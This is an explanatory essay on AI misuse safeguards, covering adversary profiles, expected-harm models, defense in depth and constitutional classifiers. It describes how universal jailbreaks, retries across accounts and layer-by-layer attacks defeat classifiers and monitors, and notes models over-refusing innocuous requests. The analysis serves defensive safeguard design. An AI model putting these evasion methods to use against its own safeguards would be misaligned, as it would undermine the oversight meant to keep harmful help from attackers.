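# Designing AI safeguards for casual and determined adversaries

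## Who misuses AI systems and what stands in their way

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops, slows or detects harmful use of an AI system. Companies that run large chatbots use several, because a model that can help a chemist or a security engineer can often also help someone who wants to poison people or break into a hospital's network. How strong the safeguards should be depends a good deal on who is trying to get past them.

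A casual adversary tries to misuse an AI system with little skill, money or persistence, and stops when it becomes troublesome. An example is a man, furious with a former colleague, who asks a chatbot for help with a poison, is refused, tries once more and gives up. A determined adversary is a person or group willing to spend substantial time, money or skill on getting a harmful result. Someone working for a group with money and months to spend, for example, might respond to a refusal by trying something else the next morning. Friction is added effort, delay, expense or exposure that makes an act harder without making it impossible. It will usually be enough to stop a casual adversary, but a determined one has the resources to keep trying.

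### What "sophistication" runs together

Policy documents tend to place attackers on a single scale from unsophisticated to sophisticated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers that twelve AI developers use in their published safety policies to help set risk thresholds for stronger safeguards. Some policies used labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. The AI company Magic more specifically described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing power, a budget that hardly any student has.

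At least four qualities are mixed up in the word:

- **Knowledge of the harmful field** is what a person already understands about virology, say, or network intrusion before opening the chatbot.
- **Skill at getting past AI safeguards** is the ability to find or make a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A good microbiologist may have none of this skill and a bored teenager may have plenty.
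- **Resources** are money, people, equipment and computing power.
- **Persistence** is how long someone keeps going after failing.

Zhang's own, finer taxonomy has six attributes because it separates an actor's organization, infrastructure and money. It grades each attribute, and the grades for time run from "impulsive" (under 24 hours) to more than six months.

Older research on terrorism, which Zhang uses to set the grades, suggests that money and persistence don't always go together. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. Among 272 American cases with usable dates, only about 5 percent involved less than a day of planning, and about four in five took longer than ten days. The usual plotter, then, had little money but was fairly patient. However, these records leave out everyone who considered an attack and dropped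 the idea, a group that would include most casual adversaries.

Intent is separate from all four qualities. An impulsive user may want many people dead, while a state-backed team may want only a company's emails. A toxicologist at a drug company has knowledge, resources and persistence but no wish to hurt anyone. Persistence is especially poor evidence of bad intent. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that models sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives honest users a reason to ask again and plead a little.

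### Four actors

| Actor | Knowledge of the field | Skill against safeguards | Resources | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive user | Low | Low | Low | Minutes or hours |
| Persistent novice | Low | Low at first | Low | Weeks or months |
| Skilled criminal | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | Days or weeks per target |
| Expert or state-backed team | High | High, or able to hire it | High | Months or years |

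Only the impulsive user is a casual adversary. The other three are all determined, in ways that call for different defenses.

Skilled criminals want a return on their effort. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a group of five people who want money, can build their own tools around AI models, and have between $50,000 and $1 million, but plan no more than about a week ahead. A safeguard that delays them for a month may well stop them from misusing the model it protects. They would then probably switch to another target, tool or method, which is called displacement.

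An expert or state-backed team can wait, and it needs less help from an AI system. The uplift, or how much the system raises the team's chance of causing harm above what other available tools allow, may therefore be smaller, but it can still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, which access to a frontier model could speed up.

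Real people will fall between these four. Zhang's other example, a radicalized graduate microbiologist, has much of an expert's knowledge but a novice's budget of less than $1,000. This person works alone for several months and can use a university laboratory.

### Why the persistent novice is the hard case

A novice is someone without expertise in the harmful field, and formal models of attacker effort measure expertise as a number. Novices differ in how persistent they are. Impulsive ones tend to give up, but others keep trying even though they know no more about the field.

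Most friction works by making people quit, so it does less to stop a persistent novice. Criminals and state teams are persistent too, but they already have much of the knowledge they need. The novice lacks that knowledge, and a language model can supply it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on a government body's tests of more than 30 advanced systems, found that models can write a detailed laboratory protocol, fitted to the reader's level of knowledge, within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. This saves an expert time, but it gives a novice a protocol they could not have written themselves.

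Lack of skill at jailbreaking may not hold the novice back for long either. The institute's testers found that basic and widely accessible jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. For every system they had tested, they also found a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a field. Someone who has one no longer needs to spend time or money getting past the safeguards for each of those requests. A novice can use a universal jailbreak that somebody else has published, provided they find it before the company fixes the weakness, and weeks of looking improve the odds.

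There is a serious counterargument. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts to develop a strong attack, and it cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A person who cannot tell a good protocol from a bad one cannot check the model's answer. Research on weapons programs that Zhang relies on also treats tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people do not pick up from written instructions, as a binding constraint. How far months of AI help can make up for a lack of this skill is an empirical question, and the answer matters more for the persistent novice than for any of the other three.

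A persistent novice is also hard to identify, because someone who asks elementary questions, misuses terms and returns the next day with more looks very much like a student.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

The best-established scale of attacker capacity comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024) on how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its abilities. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research know-how.

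| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees |
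| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND made this scale for theft, and its study excluded misuse of a model through ordinary, legitimate access. RAND acknowledged that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access, and that it had combined these into one scale for simplicity, with each level including the capacities of those below. That is reasonable for theft from a data center, which generally requires all of them together. But the scale has no place for a persistent novice, who has months to spend, as an OC3 group does, but only an OC1 budget. Even OC1 allows for some professional experience in information security, which a novice lacks.

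Researchers have nevertheless applied the levels to misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts considered how much AI would help an OC3 group gain initial access to a target's systems. The group's baseline without AI was already 60 percent, and the experts thought this competence was a main limit on how much AI could help. Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, uses the scale for its original purpose. According to the policy, the actors who would probably gain the most uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have low to medium resources. They are unlikely to be able to steal a model as an OC3 group might, so security against theft and safeguards against misuse have to stop largely different people.

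### The safeguards

**Refusal training** is the most basic measure. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, so the protection is present in every conversation and needs no separate system. Whether the model refuses depends mainly on what the person asks for. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that the apparent sophistication of the person asking had little effect on how much help models gave, while the model and the type of fraud had a much larger effect. An impulsive user and a professional may therefore get much the same first answer but differ in what they do next.

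**Classifiers on inputs and outputs** are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they protect, that check a request before the model answers or the answer before the user sees it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, classifiers sent flagged requests to a weaker model and the system told users when this happened. A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful request that it misses, and a false positive is a legitimate request or user that it blocks or flags. At launch, Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives and blocked almost all biology questions. A user who wanted help with a blood test could be sent to the weaker model because someone else might misuse virology. In August, Anthropic narrowed what the classifiers flagged, and about 85 percent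 fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in its own tests.

**Monitoring across a user's history** looks for patterns over many messages or sessions, since a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to a harmful project. Companies use related methods against distillation, where a rival queries a model in bulk to copy its abilities. Even bulk querying is hard to spot. Rescorla compares one campaign of over 3 million exchanges with the more than 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI reportedly handled in 2025. Someone seeking a single weapon sends far fewer messages, so a monitor has to rely on their content and order. Each retry adds to the monitor's record, which is an advantage over a filter that judges each message alone. Persistent novices retry a lot, but so do honest users who have been wrongly refused.

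**Account bans** remove users whom monitoring flags for misuse. A banned attacker can return by opening a new account, which may take only a new email address and a few minutes, but may be much harder if the company checks who its customers are. A user banned by mistake can lose months of saved work.

**Identity checks** make new accounts harder to open and link misuse to a named person. They also make possible **trusted access**, which gives verified users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the principle behind the company's cybersecurity program as access that scales "with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a government ID check and customer screening, and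 since September 2026 they must also sign in with a physical security key or fall back to standard access. Anthropic gives only vetted organizations access to one of its models, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, because the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology could be used for harm as well as good. Such vetting should stop most persistent novices, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. It is weaker against Zhang's radicalized microbiologist, whose credentials are genuine, and it also shuts out honest amateurs.

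Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can leave out the classifiers and cheaply undo the refusal training, and the developer cannot patch or recall copies already downloaded. Rescorla concludes that well-funded attackers, even those without AI expertise, will be able to use such models, though they must supply their own computing power and accept results slightly behind the best. Safeguards on a closed model can therefore deny these attackers only the capabilities that the best open model lacks.

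### Whom to stop, and who pays

A plain refusal is usually enough to stop an impulsive user, and it blocks little legitimate work because few legitimate users ask for help with a murder. Stopping skilled adversaries interferes more with legitimate work, because they disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and in biology the two can look nearly identical. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A classifier strict enough to catch a disguised weapons project will also catch work like this. After its August update, Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design on Fable 5, and conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

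A developer therefore has to decide which of the four actors each safeguard should stop, and how much delay, lost capability and scrutiny everyone else should put up with as a result.

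## Models of attacker effort and expected harm

A safeguard that adds fifty hours of work for each attacker might prevent most of the harm from misuse or hardly any of it, depending on how long attackers are prepared to keep going. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for converting this added effort into an estimate of expected harm. The model is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses less than a stated level of risk. The case concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm.

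### From hours to harm

The company begins by measuring evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get past safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps needed to cause harm, and the company pays a red team to try to get the assistant to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). The results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent for each member of the red team. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so instead of banning members, the company tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their hours. It bases the size of the penalty on the results of a separate red team that tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

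The model combines evasion cost with four other quantities:

- *a* is the number of attempts to cause the harm that the company expects in a year.
- *D* is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- *f(t)* is the distribution of the time *t* that attackers will put into an attempt.
- *p(t)* is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time *t*. It has three versions: *p_none* if the company never releases the assistant, *p_pre* if it releases the assistant without safeguards, and *p_post* if it releases the assistant with them.

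Threat experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f(t)* and *p_none* by judgment, and they base *p_pre* on tests of what the assistant can do. The yearly risk and the uplift are then:

```
Risk without the assistant:           R_none = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
Risk with the safeguarded assistant:  R_post = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
Uplift:                               U = R_post − R_none
```

Each integral covers all attempt lengths from zero upward. It weights the chance of success at each length by how common attempts of that length are, which gives the share of attempts that succeed. Multiplying that share by *a* gives successes per year, and multiplying the result by *D* gives damage.

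The printed formula for *R_none* has *p_pre* where the version above has *p_none*. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the definitions beside the printed formula give *p_none* as the success curve when there is no assistant. Anyone who copied the printed formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unguarded one. Since safeguards only slow people down, the calculated uplift could never be above zero, and every release would look harmless.

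The remaining step is to work out *p_post* from the red team's hours:

```
p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )
```

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests an attacker has had answered, *Q* is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the total time they need to get *r* requests past the safeguards. At three requests a day, 90 requests take 30 days. If evasion takes another 20 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards. The safeguards shift the success curve to the right, and some attackers give up after fewer answered requests than they otherwise would. *E(r)* varies between attackers, so a full calculation averages over that variation.

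The equation can also put *p_post* below *p_none*, if evasion takes longer than the assistant saves. Uplift would then be negative, which would imply that the assistant reduces harm by wasting attackers' time. That may happen for a while, but an attacker who noticed would stop using the assistant, so it is safer to set negative uplift to zero.

### Six assumptions and two limits

The calculation rests on six assumptions:

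1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, evenly spread over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and simply take longer.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from any more.

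Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a company can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. This is easy for the daily number of requests, which the company can set at the highest plausible figure. It is harder for the number of attempts, since a capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, allows for this in a model of lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, doubling the share of science and engineering graduates who make an attempt once AI can coach people through the work. The assumption about time leaves out fear, but this omission probably overstates the risk, because some people would drop a plan on learning that the company reports users to the police, however few hours the safeguard added.

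The case covers only novices with less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. This excludes impulsive users who give up the same afternoon, criminal groups, and Zhang's radicalized microbiologist, who has too much training to count as a novice. For everyone except these persistent novices, the company needs a separate argument that the assistant adds no serious risk.

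The case also weakens where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. An attacker who needs months of answers has to spend more effort on evasion and risks more bans, and the company has time to notice. But a single jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who needs only three answers, and the attack may be over before the company patches anything. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast-moving threats as an open question. They also warn that when a harm has many possible routes, any one set of test requests is unlikely to represent them well, so a red team could fail on every request while another route stayed open.

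### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the mix of attackers matters. Suppose that a harmful task takes 100 hours with an unguarded assistant and 150 with a safeguard, and that everyone who puts in the hours succeeds. The chance that a person will spend at least *x* hours is exp(−*x*/*m*), where *m* is the average for their group. There are 10,000 casual attackers, who average 20 hours, and 20 determined ones, who average 1,000.

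Without the safeguard, an attack takes 100 hours, and about 67 of the 10,000 casual attackers persist long enough to succeed (10,000 × exp(−100/20)). With the safeguard, it takes 150 hours, and 5.5 of them succeed. Successes by determined attackers fall from 18.1 to 17.2.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard adds 50 hours | Published jailbreak cuts this to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual successes | 67.4 | 5.5 | 64.1 |
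| Determined successes | 18.1 | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| All successes | 85.5 | 22.7 | 82.2 |
| Harm, if a determined success counts 100 times as much | 1,877 | 1,727 | 1,872 |

The safeguard prevents 73 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But if each success by a determined attacker does 100 times as much damage as one by a casual attacker, expected harm falls by only 8 percent. A company that counted only incidents would overestimate how much the safeguard reduces harm.

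With this distribution, a delay of *s* hours multiplies a group's successes by exp(−*s*/*m*), however long the task takes. A 50-hour delay therefore prevents 92 percent of casual successes and 5 percent of determined ones. To halve the determined successes, a safeguard would need to add 693 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work.

The 8 percent figure understates the safeguard's effect in one respect, because it is a share of all the harm, including what these people would have done without AI. If the task takes 200 hours without the assistant, determined attackers would still succeed 16.4 times, and total harm would be about 1,638 units. The unguarded assistant adds 239 units to that and the safeguarded one adds 89, so the safeguard removes 63 percent of the harm that the assistant adds. A government worried about attacks of every kind might care more about the 8 percent, but a company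 deciding whether to release a model would look at the 63 percent, which can't be calculated without *R_none*.

The word "casual" also fits poorly here, because someone who has spent 100 hours on a harmful task is no longer a casual adversary, even if most of their group quits within a day or two. All 67 casual successes in the example come from the small minority who persist that long.

### When someone publishes a jailbreak

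So far, each attacker has had to spend the 50 hours separately. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak and the added time drops to one hour, casual successes rise back to 64 and the safeguard loses almost all of its benefit. Determined attackers gain much less, since most of them would have succeeded without the published jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the same event in their model. Attackers begin at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. From then on, every attacker continues from the progress already made, at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the company's threshold because attempts take so long to finish. The company gives itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so in the simulation it acts in time. It might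 not if the task were shorter, and Clymer and colleagues say a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

The hypothetical company also tries to make jailbreaks expensive and short-lived. Its red team keeps working after the release and may search the internet and black markets, as a novice could. The company pays people who report jailbreaks and buys any that are on sale at a price a novice might conceivably pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and its classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found. Someone with 100 hours of work to do would then need a jailbreak that survived many updates, or a steady supply of new ones. But the company can only patch jailbreaks it knows about, so one that circulates in a small private group may last much longer than one on a public forum.

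### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

A published jailbreak lets thousands of people benefit from one person's work, and economists have long studied what happens to effort under such conditions. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), asked how a system's reliability depends on the separate efforts of the people who maintain it, and used the walls of a city to distinguish three cases:

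- **Total effort:** the strength of a single wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and the city's safety depends on its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

When reliability depends on total effort, the builder with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch of the wall, so the builder with the least to gain relative to their costs sets the level for everyone. Adding more builders makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

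Preventing AI models from helping with biological or chemical weapons is largely a weakest-link problem across companies. A novice who needs a good protocol can get it from whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and each new capable model adds another possible weak point. A strict company's safeguards still help if the models with weaker safeguards are also less capable, because attackers who switch to them get worse answers. A single model can have the same problem if an attacker can ask for the same answer in many different ways and needs only one of them to work.

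Mass fraud is closer to total effort, because what the fraudster earns depends on the combined effect of the AI company banning some accounts, the email provider filtering out some messages and the bank stopping some payments. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes this argument about online crime in general. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attacker who has to make money from millions of people can therefore rarely exploit one person's careless habit, even if it looks like a weak link.

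Repairing widely used software can be a best-shot problem. If one AI company finds a flaw and the software's makers fix it, everyone who installs the fix is protected, whatever the other AI companies did. Varian's categories describe defenders, but jailbreakers' efforts combine in the same way, because only the best of the thousands of people looking for a jailbreak has to succeed and publish it.

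Varian also considered an adversary who works against the defender. The chance that the system holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with the value it places on winning. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to value, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter them. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the maximum effort, and the attacker does just enough to keep the defender at that maximum. A spammer who makes a fraction of a cent per message fits the first case. Someone prepared to spend years on a massacre may well fit the second, since they value success so highly that hardly any cost would deter them.

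### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

What an attacker can afford also depends on whether the costs rise with the number of victims. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, contrasted scalable attacks, which cost little more when the number of victims *N* doubles, with targeted ones, which need fresh work for each victim:

```
Scalable attack:  C(2N) < 2 · C(N)
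Targeted attack:  C(2N) = 2 · C(N)
```

Herley gives the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who put an hour of minimum-wage work into each victim could reach 386 people. The scalable attacker reaches roughly 900,000 times as many, so to match that return, the targeted attacker's success rate multiplied by the payoff per success must be higher by the same factor. Better messages alone will not make up the difference, since personalizing phishing emails raised their success rate only 4.5 times, from 16 to 72 percent, in research that Herley cites.

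The targeted attacker must therefore pick victims who are worth far more than average and recognize them from outside. Few people qualify, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Herley (2016) calculated in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in twenty has to pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else.

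Mass phishing and spam are forms of AI misuse that scale. Making a safeguard hard to evade once does little to deter them, because the attacker spreads that effort over every message. Fifty hours spent on a jailbreak comes to less than a fifth of a second per email in a campaign of a million. Safeguards that add effort or expense to each message or account, such as usage limits and repeated bans, should do more, especially where profits per message are tiny. In targeted misuse, such as writing a tailored message to a hospital's finance director or extorting money from one particular company, the attacker spends the whole evasion effort on a single victim, but the potential gain may easily justify it.

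AI can also move an attack from one category to the other, because a language model can do the hour of work that each victim used to require. Herley's figures suggest that personalization that improved the success rate of ordinary spam by four and a half times would have to cost less than $0.00002 per email to be profitable. Even if AI-written text cost a tenth of a cent per message, that would be 50 times too much. So cheap personalized fraud makes more sense against people with savings than against everyone with an email address.

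*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* offers weak support for this picture. Across its nine models of cyberattacks, AI increased the estimated number of attacks most for phishing by amateurs and data theft by individual professional hackers. In its ransomware models, AI added many attackers against small firms but few against large ones. However, language models simulating experts supplied most of these estimates, and human experts worked through only one of the nine scenarios.

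Attempts to build a weapon do not scale and are usually not made for profit. Herley limits the economic argument to attackers who want money, and accepts that a defender facing a sufficiently motivated attacker has to block every attack. Few people face such an attacker, since even two million cybercriminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one by two billion internet users. AI companies can take less comfort from this ratio, because there are few enough leading AI models for a determined adversary to try them all.

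### When the inputs are guesses

Red teams can measure how long evasion takes, and trials with volunteers can measure how much an assistant helps. Neither can show how long a person who really wanted to kill would keep trying. The function *f(t)* is supposed to describe this, and the estimate of expected harm depends heavily on its shape.

Suppose the 10,000 casual attackers still last 20 hours on average, but a few of them are much more stubborn than before. In one such distribution, an attacker has a (20/(20 + *x*))² chance of lasting *x* hours. Without the safeguard, 278 attackers now succeed instead of 67. The safeguard reduces this to 138, so it prevents half of the successes, compared with 92 percent before. The safeguard and the average are the same in both cases, so knowing the correct average from a survey would not be enough to tell which result to believe.

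Uncertainty grows when a model multiplies several guesses together. Righetti estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic by multiplying the number of people with the right background, the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try, and the chance that an outbreak takes hold. The central estimate is 0.15 percent a year without AI, rising to about 1 percent if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no further safeguards. But the 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 percent, the same as the central estimate without AI, to 13 percent, almost 90 times as high.

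Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the analysis, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, but less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers may have anchored on the numbers already in the analysis. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists anchoring among the weaknesses of its own expert reviews. Righetti also points out that experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

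Each cyberattack model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors. They disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, which have no fixed upper limit, than about probabilities. Evidence to settle these disagreements is scarce because attackers seldom publicize their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The models also leave out how defenders would respond and don't treat rare, enormous losses separately. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

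Some models estimate the harm that would follow if AI reached a given capability. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, security experts and forecasters considered a world in which AI had made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. This result is useful to someone who already expects AI to reach that level, but it doesn't show whether AI will.

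Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none, and they have a good case when the model is used for comparisons. The worked example's finding that a fixed delay stops far more casual attackers than determined ones holds for a wide range of inputs. But a comparison isn't enough for a safety case, which has to show that the risk is below a particular threshold. If the threshold falls inside a range as wide as Righetti's, the company can get the answer it wants by choosing slightly different guesses, and an outsider would have no data to prove it wrong.

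## Defense in depth and persistent attackers

Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. A company can take this approach even if it cannot predict how long attackers will keep trying. Safety engineers often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but if the holes are in different places, nothing passes straight through. Anthropic said in 2026 that none of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 was perfect alone, but that together they made the model very difficult to misuse.

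The argument has three premises:

1. Every layer misses some attacks.
2. Different layers miss different attacks.
3. An attacker has to get past all of the layers.

Hardly anyone disputes that every layer of defense misses some attacks. If the layers miss different attacks and an attacker has to pass them all, an attack succeeds only when every layer happens to miss it, which should be much rarer than a miss by any one layer. Whether those two conditions hold depends on how the company builds the system.

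Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each added layer contributed. They took a sample of prompts that a red team had written to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried them on a version of Anthropic's model Claude with no safety training. About 16 percent succeeded. Refusal training reduced this to 14 percent, adding a classifier on inputs reduced it to 2 percent, and adding another on outputs reduced it to 0.5 percent. Refusal training made little difference here, probably because the red team had written its prompts to get around refusals. The prototype classifiers that the red team faced refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product.

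### What retries do to the arithmetic

Suppose that three layers each stop 90 percent of attempts and fail independently of one another. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so a casual adversary who tries twice and leaves has a 0.2 percent chance. But if *q* is the share of single attempts that get through, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is:

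```
P = 1 − (1 − q)^n
```

With *q* at 0.001, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Closing an account after ten attempts cuts the chance of success to about 1 percent per account. An attacker who opens 100 accounts gets 1,000 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63 percent. If each account cost $20 in fees and fresh identification, 100 accounts would cost $2,000, more than twice the budget of Zhang's radicalized microbiologist.

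Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same request 1,000 times will mostly produce the same result, so the formula overstates how well plain repetition works. An attacker who works out why an attempt failed and changes the next one will do better than the formula predicts.

An attacker who needs many answers is less likely to succeed than one who needs few, unless they have a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model of a scientific process with many steps. They assumed a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, because their most successful red teamer had got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If the steps were independent, an attacker with one try at each would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process 0.6 percent of the time, and to every step of a twenty-step process about 0.004 percent of the time.

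### Layers with the same blind spots

If half of the attempts that pass the first layer also pass the second, and half of those pass the third, then 2.5 percent of attempts get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 25 times the rate for independent layers. Each layer might still stop 90 percent of attacks when the company tests it alone, so separate tests would not reveal the problem.

| Attempts | Chance of success, independent layers | Chance of success, overlapping layers |
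|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 22% |
| 40 | 4% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

If the layers overlap, the attacker needs four accounts and $80, rather than 100 accounts and $2,000, for roughly the same chance of success. A retry limit that seemed adequate would then hardly slow attackers down.

Filters are likely to miss many of the same attacks when a company trains them on the same examples or adapts them from closely related models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared three detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which red teamers had sought information about weapons. Two were language models of different sizes, fine-tuned to recognize harmful exchanges. The third was a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the protected model's internal activations, the numbers it produces while writing an answer. The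 larger language model's scores had less in common with the probe's than with the smaller language model's. Combining the larger model with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, even though all three detectors had learned from similar data. A company adding a layer should therefore get more from a different kind of detector than from another of the same kind. However, the red teamers had not designed these attacks to fool a probe.

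### Attacking one layer at a time

Safeguards are easier to defeat when an attacker can test each one separately, because the work of defeating them adds up instead of multiplying. A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, opening it takes at most 30 tries. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that an attack developed layer by layer succeeded on 71 percent of clearly harmful requests to an open-source system, while the strongest existing attack they tried succeeded on none.

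A company can make layered safeguards harder to defeat by hiding which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write them even when a classifier made the decision. They also advise running each request through every stage even after an early one has flagged it, since a quick refusal can reveal which stage blocked it. Running every stage uses more computing power, and hiding the source of a refusal leaves honest users unsure why they were blocked. Fable 5's notices about flagged requests, for example, help a wrongly blocked student but also someone testing the classifier.

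An attacker can practice on similar layers elsewhere even when a company hides its own. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies to make their safeguard models distinctive, by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model, and to avoid publicly releasing those models or closely related ones. Even a very different layer can fail once attackers target it. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which attackers circumvented monitoring of a model's internal activations.

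Limiting retries is not among the recommendations, but it would hinder attackers who learn from failure, because they have to fail many times. Even a three-digit lock that clicks at each correct digit can take 30 tries, so with a limit of ten tries per account, an attacker could need three accounts.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the main example of layers like these on a deployed model. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

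To train the first generation, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. To vary the examples, they translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generated new attacks, and contractors supplied harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block ordinary work. The researchers then fine-tuned one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on this data. The output classifier updates its score with every word or part of a word, and can stop an answer partway through. When a new threat appears, the company can add a rule and generate training data instead of collecting examples by hand.

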